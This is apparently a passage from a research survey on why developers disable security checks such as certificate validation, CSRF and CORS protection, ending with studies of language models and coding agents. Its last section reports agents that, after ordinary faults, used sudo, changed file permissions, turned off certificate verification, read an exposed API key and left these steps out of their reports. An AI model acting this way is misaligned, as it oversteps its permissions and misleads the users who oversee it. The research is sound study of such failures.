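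The fifth step is good evidence that the apps contained trust-all code but poor evidence that the code came from Stack Overflow. Java fixes the names of these methods, so any programmer who writes a trust manager has to use them, and a code editor can generate the empty versions. Developers who had never visited the site would produce the same match. Fischer and colleagues accept that apps and posts could share a third source. They think Stack Overflow is more likely because it is the most popular forum and because snippets with more views also turned up in more apps. That correlation can't establish where the code came from, because the code is identical wherever it is written.

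The direction of copying is uncertain too. Of the 183,268 apps with an insecure TLS snippet, 182,659 matched code from a question and 22,040 matched code from an answer. People who ask for help usually paste code they already have, so some of the matching code may have gone from apps to the forum. The split may also be weak evidence of what developers read, because the reviewers found 156 answer snippets with an empty trust manager as well.

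The gap between the 183,268 apps that matched an insecure TLS snippet and the 441 that matched a secure one overstates the problem. An app that relies on Android's normal certificate check needs no special code, so it has nothing to match. The researchers also did not run the apps, and the 2015 test suggests that a good part of the trust-all code they found was never used.

Other errors made the counts too low. The method was not designed to handle deliberately scrambled code, and the researchers dropped snippets they could not convert. The study firmly established that roughly one free app in seven contained empty certificate checks, but not how many developers got them from a forum.

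Stack Overflow users had warned about the empty trust manager, but insecure snippets with warnings appeared in more apps than those without. Popular posts probably attract both warnings and copies, so this doesn't mean that the warnings encouraged copying.

### CORS and CSRF settings

Most of the scans concern certificates, partly because anyone can download an app and attack its connections. Researchers can also check CORS settings from outside, by sending a server requests that name different origins and seeing which ones it allows. For *We Still Don't Have Secure Cross-Domain Requests* (2018), Jianjun Chen, Jian Jiang and colleagues tested the 50,000 most visited websites and their subdomains this way. Just over a quarter of the subdomains that used CORS had an insecure setting.

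Servers that echoed back any origin made up only a small part of that quarter. Far more trusted every subdomain of their own site or pages loaded without encryption. Their developers had written a rule but made it too broad. Only echoing any origin amounts to switching the control off, and the scan could not show whether developers did so because of an error message.

A server's CSRF setting is harder to test from outside, so in 2020 Islam, Rahaman and colleagues read source code for *Coding Practices and Recommendations of Spring Security for Enterprise Applications*. They compared the security settings of 28 popular Spring projects on GitHub with published lists of known mistakes. Seventeen projects disabled CSRF protection, including 6 of the 8 real applications and 11 of the 20 demonstration projects, which developers publish to show how something works.

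Islam and colleagues suggest that an error could explain this. When Spring keeps the CSRF token in a cookie, it hides that cookie from JavaScript by default, so requests from a front end written in a framework such as Angular fail. Developers turn off the protection to stop the errors, although they could instead let the page's own scripts read the cookie with `withHttpOnlyFalse()`. The researchers call this explanation a "plausible answer", and it fits the Stack Overflow threads about failing Spring programs, but they did not show that any of the 17 projects had encountered the error.

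The researchers acknowledge that some of the 17 may be harmless because the client logs in with a token in a header instead of a cookie. Such tokens were common in the sample, where half the projects signed theirs with a fixed secret written into the code. They don't report how many of the 17 relied on cookies.

Demonstration projects carry an extra risk because other developers copy them. One developer, asked about a missing protection against forged logins, replied that a simple demonstration "does not need to consider CSRF attacks". That is reasonable for the demonstration, but not for an application built from it. The researchers found that insecure settings also carried over within projects. Developers often skip TLS on their own machines, and 13 of the 28 projects used the same insecure TLS configuration in development and in production.

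### The position in 2026

*Okara* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large scan, again covers Android. The researchers took the March 2025 versions of 20,000 popular apps from Google Play and 20,000 from AppChina, a Chinese app store. They automatically opened each app, tapped through its screens and attacked its connections with an untrusted certificate and with a genuine one for the wrong domain name. Of the 37,349 apps they could test, 8,374 (22%) accepted at least one of these certificates.

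The rate differed widely between the stores, at 39.4% for AppChina and 3.2% for Google Play. Google has added a configuration system for certificate rules and introduced safeguards in its store. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2020) examined both measures.

The difference between the Google Play figure and the 13.8% that Fischer and colleagues found isn't evidence of a decline, because Fischer and colleagues counted code that was present, while Yang and colleagues counted successful attacks. Both of the newer rates are probably too low because the automated tester tapped at random. In a trial on 100 apps, random tapping found between 58% and 74% of the apps that a person had shown to be vulnerable.

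Vulnerable apps usually verified some of their connections and not others. In the median vulnerable app from AppChina, 10% of connections accepted a false certificate. Yang and colleagues examined 100 popular vulnerable apps by hand and found that the unverified connections carried logins or account sessions in 39 apps, program code such as updates in 27, and payments in 13. An attacker who can replace an update can run their own code on the phone.

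To find the code responsible, the researchers then reran the vulnerable apps with tools that record which method approves each certificate. They located the flaw in 51% of these apps. They attributed 59% of the flawed snippets to the apps' own developers and 41% to third-party libraries.

The attribution works by package name, the label that Java code carries to identify its maker. The researchers took names that appeared in more than one app and matched them to known libraries where they could. Everything they could not identify stayed with the app's developers, so the library share is a minimum. (Elsewhere the paper puts the identified libraries' share of snippets at 35%.)

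A few libraries did most of the damage. Five of them, all from Chinese companies, were responsible for more than 80% of the flaws that the researchers traced to libraries:

| Library | Provider | Vulnerable apps containing the flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| JPush | Aurora | 558 |
| UMeng+ | UMeng | 414 |
| Bugly | Tencent | 335 |
| Map SDK | Baidu | 275 |
| JVerification | Aurora | 156 |

If a library's programmer switched off a check to get past an error, that decision reached hundreds of apps whose developers never saw the error. Counting apps therefore overstates how many people chose to disable a check. Because the flaw is in the library, many of the developers who shipped it can fix it only by updating or replacing the library.

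Few vulnerable apps were fixed quickly. Yang and colleagues collected old versions of 100 vulnerable apps, one for every three months over five years. The median app was vulnerable for 1,384 days, and only 13% were repaired in that period. The researchers had also emailed the developers of 726 vulnerable apps, but none had replied when the team submitted its paper.

The most common flaws were still empty trust managers and name checks that always return "true". Another flaw was more directly a response to an error. Many Android apps show web pages in a built-in browser window, and when that window rejects a certificate, Android calls a method named `onReceivedSslError`. The safe response is to cancel the connection. In many AppChina apps, the method always let the connection proceed, while in apps from Google Play it almost never did.

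Other apps proceeded only if a debugging option was on, or asked the user to choose. Some trust managers ran a real check but caught and ignored the exception it raised. In all these cases a programmer wrote code to suppress the failure of a certificate check. A scan still can't show whether the programmer had run into such an error or only expected one.

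## Why developers choose it: experiments, interviews and records of debugging

Researchers had to study people as well as code to learn why programmers switch off security checks. They gave developers and system administrators problems to solve and watched what they did, interviewed the developers of vulnerable apps, and read records of administrators solving access problems on live systems.

### Where the answer comes from

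Stack Overflow might lead careful developers to write insecure code, or careless developers might prefer Stack Overflow. An experiment can separate the two explanations, because the researchers decide who reads what. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe one, first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking For*, in which 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, wrote security-related code under time pressure. One group could consult only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only books, and a fourth could use anything.

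The Stack Overflow group wrote code that was significantly less secure than that of the groups with the documentation or the books, but the documentation group produced significantly less working code than the Stack Overflow group. A developer with a deadline notices within minutes that code doesn't work, but may never notice that it is insecure. Only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened during the study contained secure code.

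One task involved a server certificate, and the others concerned stored data, phone permissions and communication between parts of an app. Because the comparison pools all the tasks, it measures insecure code in general, not how many people dealt with the certificate by switching off the check.

The groups were also small, at 13 or 14 people each. Participants did not have to maintain the code or answer for it to a customer, and developers at work rarely have to rely on a single source. The experiment does show that the source makes a difference, because participants in the Stack Overflow group did not choose to use it.

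### Test servers without a valid certificate

For *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (2013), Fahl, Harbach and colleagues questioned developers who had shipped the flaw. (SSL is the older name for TLS.) They had examined 100 Android apps and 150 iPhone apps in detail, and wrote to the 78 developers of the 82 vulnerable ones. Half replied, and 14 agreed to an interview by telephone or email. Many of the others who replied mentioned constraints from their legal departments.

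Five of the 14 developers said their test server had a self-signed certificate, which the server's owner signs instead of a certificate authority. Clients reject these certificates by default because anyone can make one. They said they got past the error by writing code that accepted every certificate, or copying it from a forum, and then forgot to remove it before releasing the app.

Developers can easily admit forgetting to a researcher who has just reported a security hole, so the interviews alone might overstate how often it happens. But the FTC's complaint against Credit Karma describes the same sequence. The Stack Overflow askers who wanted something quick for debugging were at an earlier stage of the same process.

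Other developers wanted the live app to accept unusual certificates. One used a self-signed certificate because it was free and "CA-signed certificates cost a lot". Another had a client whose certificate came from an authority that Android did not recognise, as happens with company proxies. A third had customers who ran their own login servers with self-signed certificates.

The developer of a blogging app faced the same demand from users. Android offered no ready-made warning to show them, and "it was a lot easier to simply accept all self-signed certificates". Everyone who used the app lost the protection because some users had blogs with self-signed certificates. Fahl and colleagues counted only the five test-server cases, so the interviews don't show which of the other reasons was most common.

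The price of certificates matters less now, because the authority Let's Encrypt has issued free ones since 2015. But neither it nor any other public authority certifies a test server that has only a private name, such as `test.local`.

### What developers believed the check did

Three of the five developers with test servers recognised the danger once the researchers had explained it. One of the other two had connected a phone to a Wi-Fi hotspot on a laptop and recorded the app's traffic with Wireshark, a program for inspecting network data. The traffic was encrypted, and the developer wrote, "So I really cannot see what the problem is here". The test ruled out an eavesdropper, but not an attacker who answers in the server's place.

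Another developer had checked only whether a certificate had expired. After the warning, the developer added a check of the server's name but still accepted self-signed certificates. The new check was worthless because anyone can make a self-signed certificate with any name in it. The firm behind an online banking app needed two attempts to fix it, even though the researchers had sent the necessary code.

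Misunderstanding was not limited to inexperienced developers. One team usually built large Java systems for web services but had little practice with phones. The team said that when a certificate problem appeared in one of its first apps, "we just implemented the first working solution we found on the Internet". Two iPhone developers had vulnerable apps because of the frameworks they had built on, without ever meeting an error or choosing to disable anything. One of them found on inspection that the networking library left certificate validation off by default.

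All 78 developers had received an explanation of the flaw and a recommendation to fix it. Three months later, the researchers downloaded the apps again:

| | Developers | Apps fixed after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 14 | 9 |
| Not interviewed | 64 | 12 |

Fahl and colleagues say that 73% of the developers did not fix the problem, but this counts six apps that had disappeared from the stores. Without those six, the number is 51 of 78, or 65%. The rows differ partly because people who agree to discuss a flaw with a stranger are probably more willing to fix it. The second row is more informative because most of these developers left the flaw in place after being told about it, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

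### Error messages that leave out the cause

A user of an FTP (file transfer) server could not download a video, and the server's log showed "Permission Denied" with the file's name. The administrator set the file's permissions to 777, changed its owner, and removed the setting that limited who could log in. Two of these changes opened the server to more people, but the download still failed. The cause was `deny_file`, a setting that lists patterns of file names the server must refuse. The video's name matched one of them.

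Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, use this real case to show how an administrator who doesn't know the cause ends up guessing. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, collected such cases from administrators' forums and mailing lists. In 38.1% of them, the change that fixed the problem granted more access than it should have. Many of these mistakes came from trial and error, which Xu and colleagues attribute largely to poor information in error messages.

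People tend to post about problems they can't solve, so the 38.1% figure describes hard cases and leaves out the many denials that an administrator resolves in two minutes. Forum records also aren't enough to show that the messages were to blame, because a badly explained problem may also be hard to solve.

#### What the messages omit

To fix an access error without granting any other access, an administrator needs to know which account the system refused, what that account was trying to do and what it was trying to reach. Shen and colleagues looked for these three facts in the logs of five widely used servers: the Apache web server, the PostgreSQL database, two FTP servers and a file server.

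With the default settings, the share of refusals that left nothing in the log ranged from 14% in one FTP server to 65% in the file server. The messages that did exist usually did not name the account that was refused, including 102 of Apache's 115 messages and 275 of PostgreSQL's 374. The account is hard to guess because a web application normally connects to its database under its own account, not that of the person who complained.

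PostgreSQL's typical message is "permission denied for table", followed by the table's name. PostgreSQL has 12 kinds of privilege, and the message doesn't identify the missing one, so the administrator has to work it out. Apache used one generic code for refusals based on the visitor's address, the type of request or the server's environment settings.

The programmers of these servers could have included the missing details with little effort. In four of the five programs, the details were available in the same function as the check for at least 95% of the messages. In the fifth, the file server, the figure was 71%.

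#### A randomised test of better messages

Shen and colleagues then tested whether the messages cause the bad repairs. They recruited 32 professional server administrators and randomly gave half of them the ordinary logs and the other half logs with the missing details added. Everyone had the same manuals, a practice problem, and 30 minutes for each of six real access problems, three on an FTP server and three on PostgreSQL.

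The group with ordinary logs made 27 insecure repairs in 96 attempts (28%), while the group with fuller logs made one. The first group also failed to finish nearly a fifth of its tasks, while the second finished all of them.

In one PostgreSQL problem, a user needed `REFERENCES`, a fairly obscure privilege for creating a table whose rows point to rows in another table. Some participants tried other privileges at random, and when those didn't work they granted `ALL`, which also lets the user delete the table's contents. Half of the participants with ordinary logs granted `ALL`. Participants who did so in the PostgreSQL problems said afterwards that they would have granted only what was necessary if they had seen the fuller message.

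The researchers scored strictly, and most of the 27 repairs were milder than trust-all code. Twenty gave one database user more privileges than the task required. Four deleted a setting, which also removed the restrictions on individual users. Only three gave every user access to something, one of them with `chmod 777`. The test is therefore good evidence about loosening a control but weaker evidence about switching one off.

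An unhelpful message did not always lead to an insecure repair. Participants gave the log for one FTP problem the lowest rating, 1.3 out of 5, because it showed little more than the name of an internal function. Yet nobody repaired that problem insecurely. People loosen a control when doing so makes the error go away, and granting more access would probably not have helped here because another program was occupying the port that the server needed.

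The researchers were testing their own tool on two servers whose logs they had already studied. No real data was at risk, but the participants had more time to read the manual than an administrator with a queue of complaints. A second trial by the same team, reported in *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023), had 20 participants, nine of them graduate students, and used five problems about file permissions and web-server settings. Of the repairs made without special help, 44% were insecure.

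#### Certificate errors

Those trials concern access to files and databases. The closest evidence on certificates is *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (Ukrop, Kraus and colleagues, 2019), a study of 75 people at an industry IT conference. Participants investigated several certificate errors and judged how much they would trust each connection. Some saw reworded error messages and redesigned documentation.

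Few participants treated a flawed certificate as simply good or bad. They too readily trusted self-signed certificates, the kind that Fahl's developers had on their test servers, and certificates that broke a *name constraint*, a limit on the domains that an authority may certify. Many did not understand the name constraint error. Small changes to the wording improved both their understanding and their judgement of whether to trust the connection.

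The study shows that wording affects what people in IT think of a bad certificate, but its participants did not have a failing program to repair. Nobody in this group of studies has tested whether wording also affects the code they write. Python's `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` already identifies the check that failed, unlike many of the server logs. A developer behind a company proxy still needs to learn whose certificate arrived and where to add the missing issuer.

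### Security as one job among several

Fahl and colleagues concluded that most developers are not mainly concerned with network security and want to "make it work". Developers could want this and still care about security. Ten of the 14 developers interviewed accepted help, and seven of those went further than they had to by pinning. Only one said that insecure connections should not be taken too seriously. But these were volunteers talking to security researchers, and the developers who cared least were presumably among those who never answered the email.

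Interviews with other developers gave similar results. Balebako, Marsh and colleagues interviewed 13 app developers and then ran an online survey for *The Privacy and Security Behaviors of Smartphone App Developers*. Security and privacy competed with customers' feature requests and with the company's way of making money. Small companies lacked established security practices, and their developers relied on people they knew for advice.

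System administrators are supposed to handle security as part of their job, but it isn't their only priority. In *Security issues should be addressed immediately regardless of who created it*, Bondar and Assal (2026) found from seven interviews and a survey of 124 administrators in North America that administrators usually ranked security near the top of their concerns but had to divide their time between it and other work. They studied how administrators decide to deal with known vulnerabilities, so their findings apply only indirectly to how people respond to error messages.

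Complaints also push administrators toward granting too much access. Shen and colleagues point out that users tell the administrator when the system refuses them, but rarely notice or report that they can see too much. An administrator who grants too much access therefore hears nothing more about the problem, possibly for years.

### Repairs that take more steps

On Unix-like systems, a web server can read a page only if its account has permission, controlled by the `x` bit, to pass through every directory above the file. If the account lacks that permission on one directory, the narrow fix is to find that directory and grant the account permission there. Forum answers commonly suggest applying `chmod 777` to everything below the home directory instead, which works without finding the directory that caused the error.

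With Apache's own access rules, too, granting too much access can be easier than granting the right amount. In a case that *Multiview* adapts from a forum, a volunteer needs to see one year's applications, but only staff may read the applications folder. The administrator could solve this by writing a new block of configuration for that year's subfolder. Adding the volunteer to the staff group takes only one change, but it lets her read everything the staff can read. The top-voted answer in the original thread recommended disabling Apache's access control completely.

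Fahl and colleagues found the same imbalance with certificates. Developers could remove validation with a few lines from a forum, but pinning required custom code, which the interviewed developers said they would not have known how to add without help.

Several of these causes have support from more than one kind of study:

| Cause | Records of real problems | Interviews and surveys | Experiments |
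|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that omit the cause | Trial and error in the cases of Xu and colleagues | | 27 insecure repairs with ordinary logs, 1 with fuller logs |
| Test servers without valid certificates | The Credit Karma complaint; askers on Stack Overflow | 5 of 14 developers | |
| Security as a side task | | Balebako and colleagues; Bondar and Assal | |
| A correct repair that takes more steps | Advice to use `chmod 777` or disable Apache's access control | The blogging app | `ALL` granted after other privileges failed |

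The evidence is strongest for the influence of the messages, because the forum cases show the problem in real systems and the randomised trial shows that changing the message changes the repair. Nobody has run a comparable trial for test servers, but a regulator's documents and the developers' own accounts agree, and the explanation needs few assumptions. The idea that developers put other work ahead of security rests on what people say about their priorities. Acar and colleagues put all their groups under time pressure, so their experiment can't show what developers would have done with more time.

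The effect of the extra steps is hard to separate from the effect of the messages. In the `REFERENCES` problem, the fuller log showed participants which privilege was missing. This explained the error and also reduced the correct repair to a single command, so granting `ALL` no longer saved them any work.

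## Controlled tests of language models: answering programmers and acting on errors

Shen and colleagues gave administrators servers with access problems and scored each repair. A researcher could test a language model the same way, by giving it a failing program with its error message and checking whether the repaired program still had its security control. The experiments in this section differ because the model either never saw an error or saw one that had little to do with the check it switched off.

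### New code from nine open models

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared Stack Overflow answers with the output of nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rashidi sent the models 31 programming tasks, almost all involving security, as plain requests with an instruction to return one complete solution. Rashidi also searched Stack Overflow for the same tasks and kept the largest block of code from each answer with a positive score. This produced 411 samples from models and 117 from people. Two of the models contributed only five samples between them because their hosting service limited requests.

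A program then scored every sample with regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns. One pattern for CORS matches a wildcard origin, and another matches a named origin. A match shows that the text appears somewhere in the sample, possibly in a comment, and Rashidi warns that it doesn't prove the code is secure. Rahman and colleagues searched Python answers for risky function names in much the same way.

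Rashidi looked for disabled CSRF protection in only one task, which was to add OAuth login (signing in through an account held elsewhere) to a Java application built on Spring Security. One of the eight human answers disabled the protection, and none of the twelve model answers did. The summary table gives this as 12% against 0%, a difference of one answer. Even if models disabled the protection in one answer out of five, a sample of twelve would contain no such answer about 7% of the time. Rashidi writes that some models switched Spring's protection off, but the paper's tables show no such case.

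Most samples from both sources matched neither the pattern for disabled protection nor the one for protective code. That is usually fine in Spring, which enables the protection by default. But nothing was failing in this test, whereas the five askers whom Meng and colleagues found accepting `csrf().disable()` all had a broken program. A model that leaves Spring's default alone in a new application might still disable the protection when a developer pastes in a `403` error.

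CORS gives a little more to go on, because Rashidi ran that task in three languages:

| Language | Wildcard origin, human answers | Wildcard origin, model answers | Named origin, human answers | Named origin, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 4 of 8 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 9 of 15 |
| JavaScript | 1 of 8 | 6 of 14 | 2 of 8 | 10 of 14 |
| Go | 1 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 10 of 12 |
| All three | 6 of 24 (25%) | 13 of 41 (32%) | 7 of 24 (29%) | 29 of 41 (71%) |

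The overall gap between 25% for people and 32% for models means little, because two more wildcards among the human answers would have reversed the order. People used the wildcard more often than models in Python but less often in JavaScript and Go. Rashidi writes that people used it more often in general, but that is true only of the Python samples.

Some samples matched both patterns. In Go, the 12 model answers produced 15 matches, so at least three contained both a wildcard and a named origin. They may have given the developer a choice, or mentioned the alternative in a comment. The model samples were also longer, averaging 50 lines against 14, which gave both secure and insecure patterns more text to match.

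One of the model answers that Rashidi prints allows every origin and includes a comment to restrict the list in production. Credit Karma and its contractor had a similar understanding that a certificate validation setting was only for testing, but it shipped anyway. However, the scoring doesn't depend on what data each interface serves, so some of the 13 wildcards may be harmless because the data is public.

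The models did better on login tokens. A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a signed piece of text that a client sends to show who has logged in, and a server that skips the signature check will accept a forged token. Rashidi's patterns found a signature check in 41 of 43 model answers and in 13 of 20 human ones. One model answer, and no human answer, matched the pattern for a loosened check. The human answers were often fragments that replied to a narrower question, so a missing match doesn't mean that someone removed the check.

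### Repairs on request

Rashidi also gave the models 21 short programs, each with one known flaw, and told them to fix the security vulnerability and return the corrected code. A repair counted only if the insecure pattern was gone and the expected secure pattern was present. The models succeeded in 101 of 131 attempts (77%).

One of the programs sent a wildcard CORS header, and all seven attempts replaced it correctly. Another accepted login tokens without verifying the signature, and five of seven attempts turned verification on. The samples are tiny, but the models seem to identify both settings as flaws once told that there is a flaw. A developer with a CORS error asks for the opposite change, because the browser is blocking something the developer wants to allow.

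In 16% of attempts the model deleted the insecure code without adding the expected defence. In one of Rashidi's two examples, the model removes a wildcard origin. That change would be safe because the browser's strict default would then apply, though it would cut off other websites that need the data. The other example is a real failure, because the model deletes a weak password hash and leaves the program storing passwords as plain text.

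In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave similar tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They looked for patches that passed the available functional checks but were still insecure. A code scanner and a scoring formula picked out candidates, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They confirmed 170 such patches in 1,030 runs, about one run in six.

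In 82 of the 170, the agent had left out a protection that the task needed. In another 52 it had introduced a vulnerability, and in the remaining 36 its defence was too weak. In one task, a program built a shell command from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

Bai and colleagues gave the agents code that was already insecure or a task that called for secure code, so a missing protection usually means that the agent never added one, not that it switched off a check that had just refused something. A few of the 52 introduced vulnerabilities could be removed checks, but a new vulnerability can also be another kind of flaw, such as an unsafe way of running commands. The results are relevant to fixes that disable security controls mainly because a program with its security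 check removed also passes a functional test that tries only permitted actions.

### Questions about code whose check is already off

Developers also ask for help with code in which somebody disabled a check long ago. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, measured how often GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 pointed out such a problem without being asked to look for one. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results describe models from around 2024.

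The researchers collected 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained vulnerable code and sent them to the models as prompts. People on the site had already pointed out the vulnerability in half of the questions but not in the other half. The models warned about the insecure code in 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

One question concerned a Python script that read web addresses from a text file, visited each one with the Requests library and saved the resulting address. Every saved address ended in `%0A`, the code for a line break. The asker didn't mention that the script also contained `verify=False`, which makes Requests accept any certificate. All three models correctly explained the stray characters and suggested removing them with Python's `strip()` function, but none mentioned the certificate setting.

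No model disabled anything in this exchange, and the asker gave no hint of why the setting was there. They may have run into a certificate error months earlier or copied the line from somebody else. They would now have a working script and no reason to look at that line again. Most readers of the trust-all answers that Chen and colleagues collected saw no warning either.

A developer who asks about line breaks may not want a security review, and people stop reading warnings that appear every time, so there is a case for a model keeping to the question. But people can't ask about a flaw they haven't noticed, and one sentence about the setting would have taken this asker very little time to read.

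The models flagged exposed sensitive information and unsafe handling of input much more often than some other flaws, such as letting outsiders control file names. Their warnings usually included more information about the cause, the possible attack and the fix than warnings on Stack Overflow did. Adding a short phrase about security to the prompt somewhat increased the number of warnings.

Sajadi and colleagues first read conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared publicly up to October 2023. Security came up in 102 technical conversations. Of these, 80 were conceptual discussions or requests for code and explanations, and only 13 were about a programming problem or trouble with a library, where a certificate error would normally belong. Because the counts include only conversations that mentioned security, they don't show how often it comes up in each kind. About half the mentions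 (54) were general remarks with no detail about implementation, which would not have told the developer with the `%0A` problem which setting to change.

### Agents that run into errors

A coding agent can carry out its own suggestions at once, whereas a suggestion in a chat window has no effect until a developer copies it. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and introduced harmless faults. They use the term *accidental meltdown* for unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows such a fault when nobody is attacking or misleading the agent.

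The agents worked in a container, an isolated environment where the researchers could simulate faults. In some runs, a file or piece of software was missing. In others, the agent's account had no permission to read the file the user had asked about. The remaining faults were on the web, where a page lacked the details the user wanted or the server returned `404` (not found) or `429` (too many requests).

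Jha and colleagues mainly tested GPT-5 in four harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and permissions. The harnesses were OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, the HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code. The researchers then ran smaller tests with other OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20, and a pilot with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. They gave Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code full access to files and the command line, which they argue is how many people run these agents.

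The researchers used language models and three rounds of expert review to draw up a list of 13 unsafe behaviours. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the record of each run, labelled the behaviours and rated their severity. It also judged whether the agent had planned, attempted or completed each one, and whether the agent had told the user. The grader could refer doubtful runs for review, but the counts depend heavily on its judgement.

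Of the 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents omitted about half of these behaviours from their final reports to the user.

Agents mostly did things unrelated to switching off a check, such as searching through unrelated files and websites, emailing strangers to ask for a missing file and making claims without evidence. In GPT-5's 912 runs with a fault, the grader recorded 1,108 behaviours of medium or high severity. Changes to access controls and weakened transport security (the encryption and certificate checks that protect a connection) are the two categories that cover an agent weakening a security control itself. Together they account for 108 of the behaviours, just under one in ten.

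The table shows these two categories beside two related ones, again for GPT-5 only:

| Fault that the researchers planned | Runs | Changed access controls | Weakened transport security | Sought or used administrator rights | Told the user to weaken a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File that the account may not read | 72 | 8 | 0 | 22 | 42 |
| File reserved for the administrator | 72 | 5 | 0 | 44 | 22 |
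| Web address returns `404` | 480 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Web address returns `429` | 72 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Page lacks the requested details | 72 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing file or missing software | 144 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Permission errors

The two permission faults come closest to directly testing whether an agent fixes an error by disabling a security control, because in both a working control blocked the agent. In one task the user asked for a summary of a file, and in the other for a single value from a protected file. In the container, the agent could also use `sudo` to run programs with administrator rights without a password.

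GPT-5 changed access controls 13 times in these 144 runs, so in at most 9% of them. Some of the 13 changes may not be fixes that disable a security control, because the count includes any attempt to change who can read a protected file, such as changing its ownership or copying it somewhere readable. The category doesn't distinguish `chmod 777` from a change that gives one account access to one file.

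The agents' 9% rate may be low because they could use `sudo` to read the file without changing its permissions. The grader recorded 66 attempts to find or use administrator rights. The administrators in Shen and colleagues' trial had to change the settings so that somebody else could get access, so their 28% rate of insecure repairs is not comparable with the agents' rate.

The agent arguably had permission to read the file with `sudo`, because the user had asked for the contents and the machine's owner had allowed the agent to use the command. Jha and colleagues, however, treat this as crossing a boundary without first checking with the user. Changing the file's permissions is harder to defend, because the change stays in place after the task ends and can give other accounts access to the file.

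In one run, the user asked an agent using GPT-5.4 for one value from a protected file. After it was denied access, the agent searched the surrounding folders, read a log of past administrator commands and discovered that it could use `sudo` itself. It then listed the container's environment variables, which happened to include the command that had created the file and the researchers' OpenAI key. The agent found the value in that list and returned it without opening the file or changing its permissions.

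In the same 144 runs, agents told the user to weaken or get around a control 64 times. Jha and colleagues count this as unsafe when the agent supplies concrete commands. But telling the user which account needs read access and how to grant it can be the correct repair, and it leaves the decision with a person. The 64 cases include both kinds of advice, in unknown proportions.

With the same model, the harness made a clear difference. Magentic-One made 10 of the 13 changes to access controls, HAL made the other three, and Codex and Claw Code made none.

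### Certificate checks switched off after web errors

GPT-5 weakened transport security 95 times. Of these cases, 70 came from the 480 `404` runs, about one for every seven runs, and 24 came from the 72 `429` runs, one for every three. Claw Code accounted for 51 of the 95 cases and Codex for five, although each harness ran the same number of tasks.

Turning off certificate verification can't fix either error. Over an encrypted connection, the client checks the certificate before it sends the request, and the server returns a code such as `404` only afterwards. By the time an agent sees the code, the check has already passed or been skipped. If it passed, turning it off removed protection but was not a disabling fix, because no control had blocked anything.

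Besides disabled certificate checks, the category also includes attempts to fetch a page over plain HTTP after HTTPS had failed, and steps that the agent proposed but didn't take. In one of the printed `404` runs, the agent tried the address with both `https` and `http` and got the same error each time. A plain HTTP request gives up encryption as well as the certificate check, so it is no safer than `verify=False`, but people also try it out of habit when an address doesn't work. Jha and colleagues don't report how many of the 95 were of this kind.

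The test environment could also have caused real certificate errors. The researchers faked the web faults with mitmproxy, which intercepts encrypted traffic as a company proxy does. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, the tool can decrypt this traffic only if the client trusts the certificate authority that comes with it. Any program in the container that didn't trust that authority would have rejected the connection.

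At least one agent met a certificate error while trying to fetch a data file, and it retried with verification switched off. The server then returned `429`. The agent disguised itself as a web browser, tried again several times without proper verification, and finally emailed the site's owner to ask for a copy. Its closing report, as printed in the paper, lists the requests over HTTPS and plain HTTP, the disguise and the email, but doesn't mention that it had switched off verification.

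That first step is a disabling fix, and the study's own proxy is the most likely cause of the certificate error. But the study groups its results by the fault the researchers planned, not by the error the agent saw just before it acted, so this run would count as a weakened connection under `429`. Other certificate errors could be hidden among the 95 in the same way.

Two other runs suggest that certificate errors did not always occur. In the `404` run with both versions of the address, the HTTPS requests reached the fake error page. In another run, the agent found that the certificate settings in its environment pointed to mitmproxy, which suggests that the researchers had configured at least some programs to trust it. But programs can ignore such settings, as the extension in Cisco's support case ignored the machine's trust list.

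The 95 cases are therefore a mixture of plain HTTP requests, checks that agents removed for no reason and checks that they disabled to fix an error, and the published counts don't separate them. Counting the last group would require searching the records for certificate errors that came before the change. Runs with a certificate error would be especially useful because they reproduce the situation of a developer behind a company proxy.

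### Newer models and longer effort

Each newer model weakened transport security more often, from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The rate also rose with size across the three versions of GPT-5.4. Four other behaviours, including getting around limits on remote access, followed the same pattern, but changes to access controls did not. GPT-5 also generally weakened transport security more often when the researchers made it reason for longer.

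There is less evidence for this trend than there is on GPT-5. Jha and colleagues gave each of the other models 84 runs per harness, only nine of them for each permission fault. The trend also covers a single company's models, and the researchers say they don't yet know how far it extends to others. It may arise simply because more capable agents do more. Runs with unsafe behaviour took significantly more steps than the other runs with a fault, and an agent that gives up after the first `404` never changes its certificate settings.

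Jha and colleagues call their findings a lower bound because they tested a fixed set of single faults, and real systems produce many more. That is reasonable for the variety of unsafe behaviour, but it doesn't make 64.9% a minimum for everyday work. In the `404` runs, the file did not exist at the address the user gave, so the agent had no straightforward way to finish. Many errors in ordinary programming have a proper fix, and an agent that finds it doesn't need a workaround.

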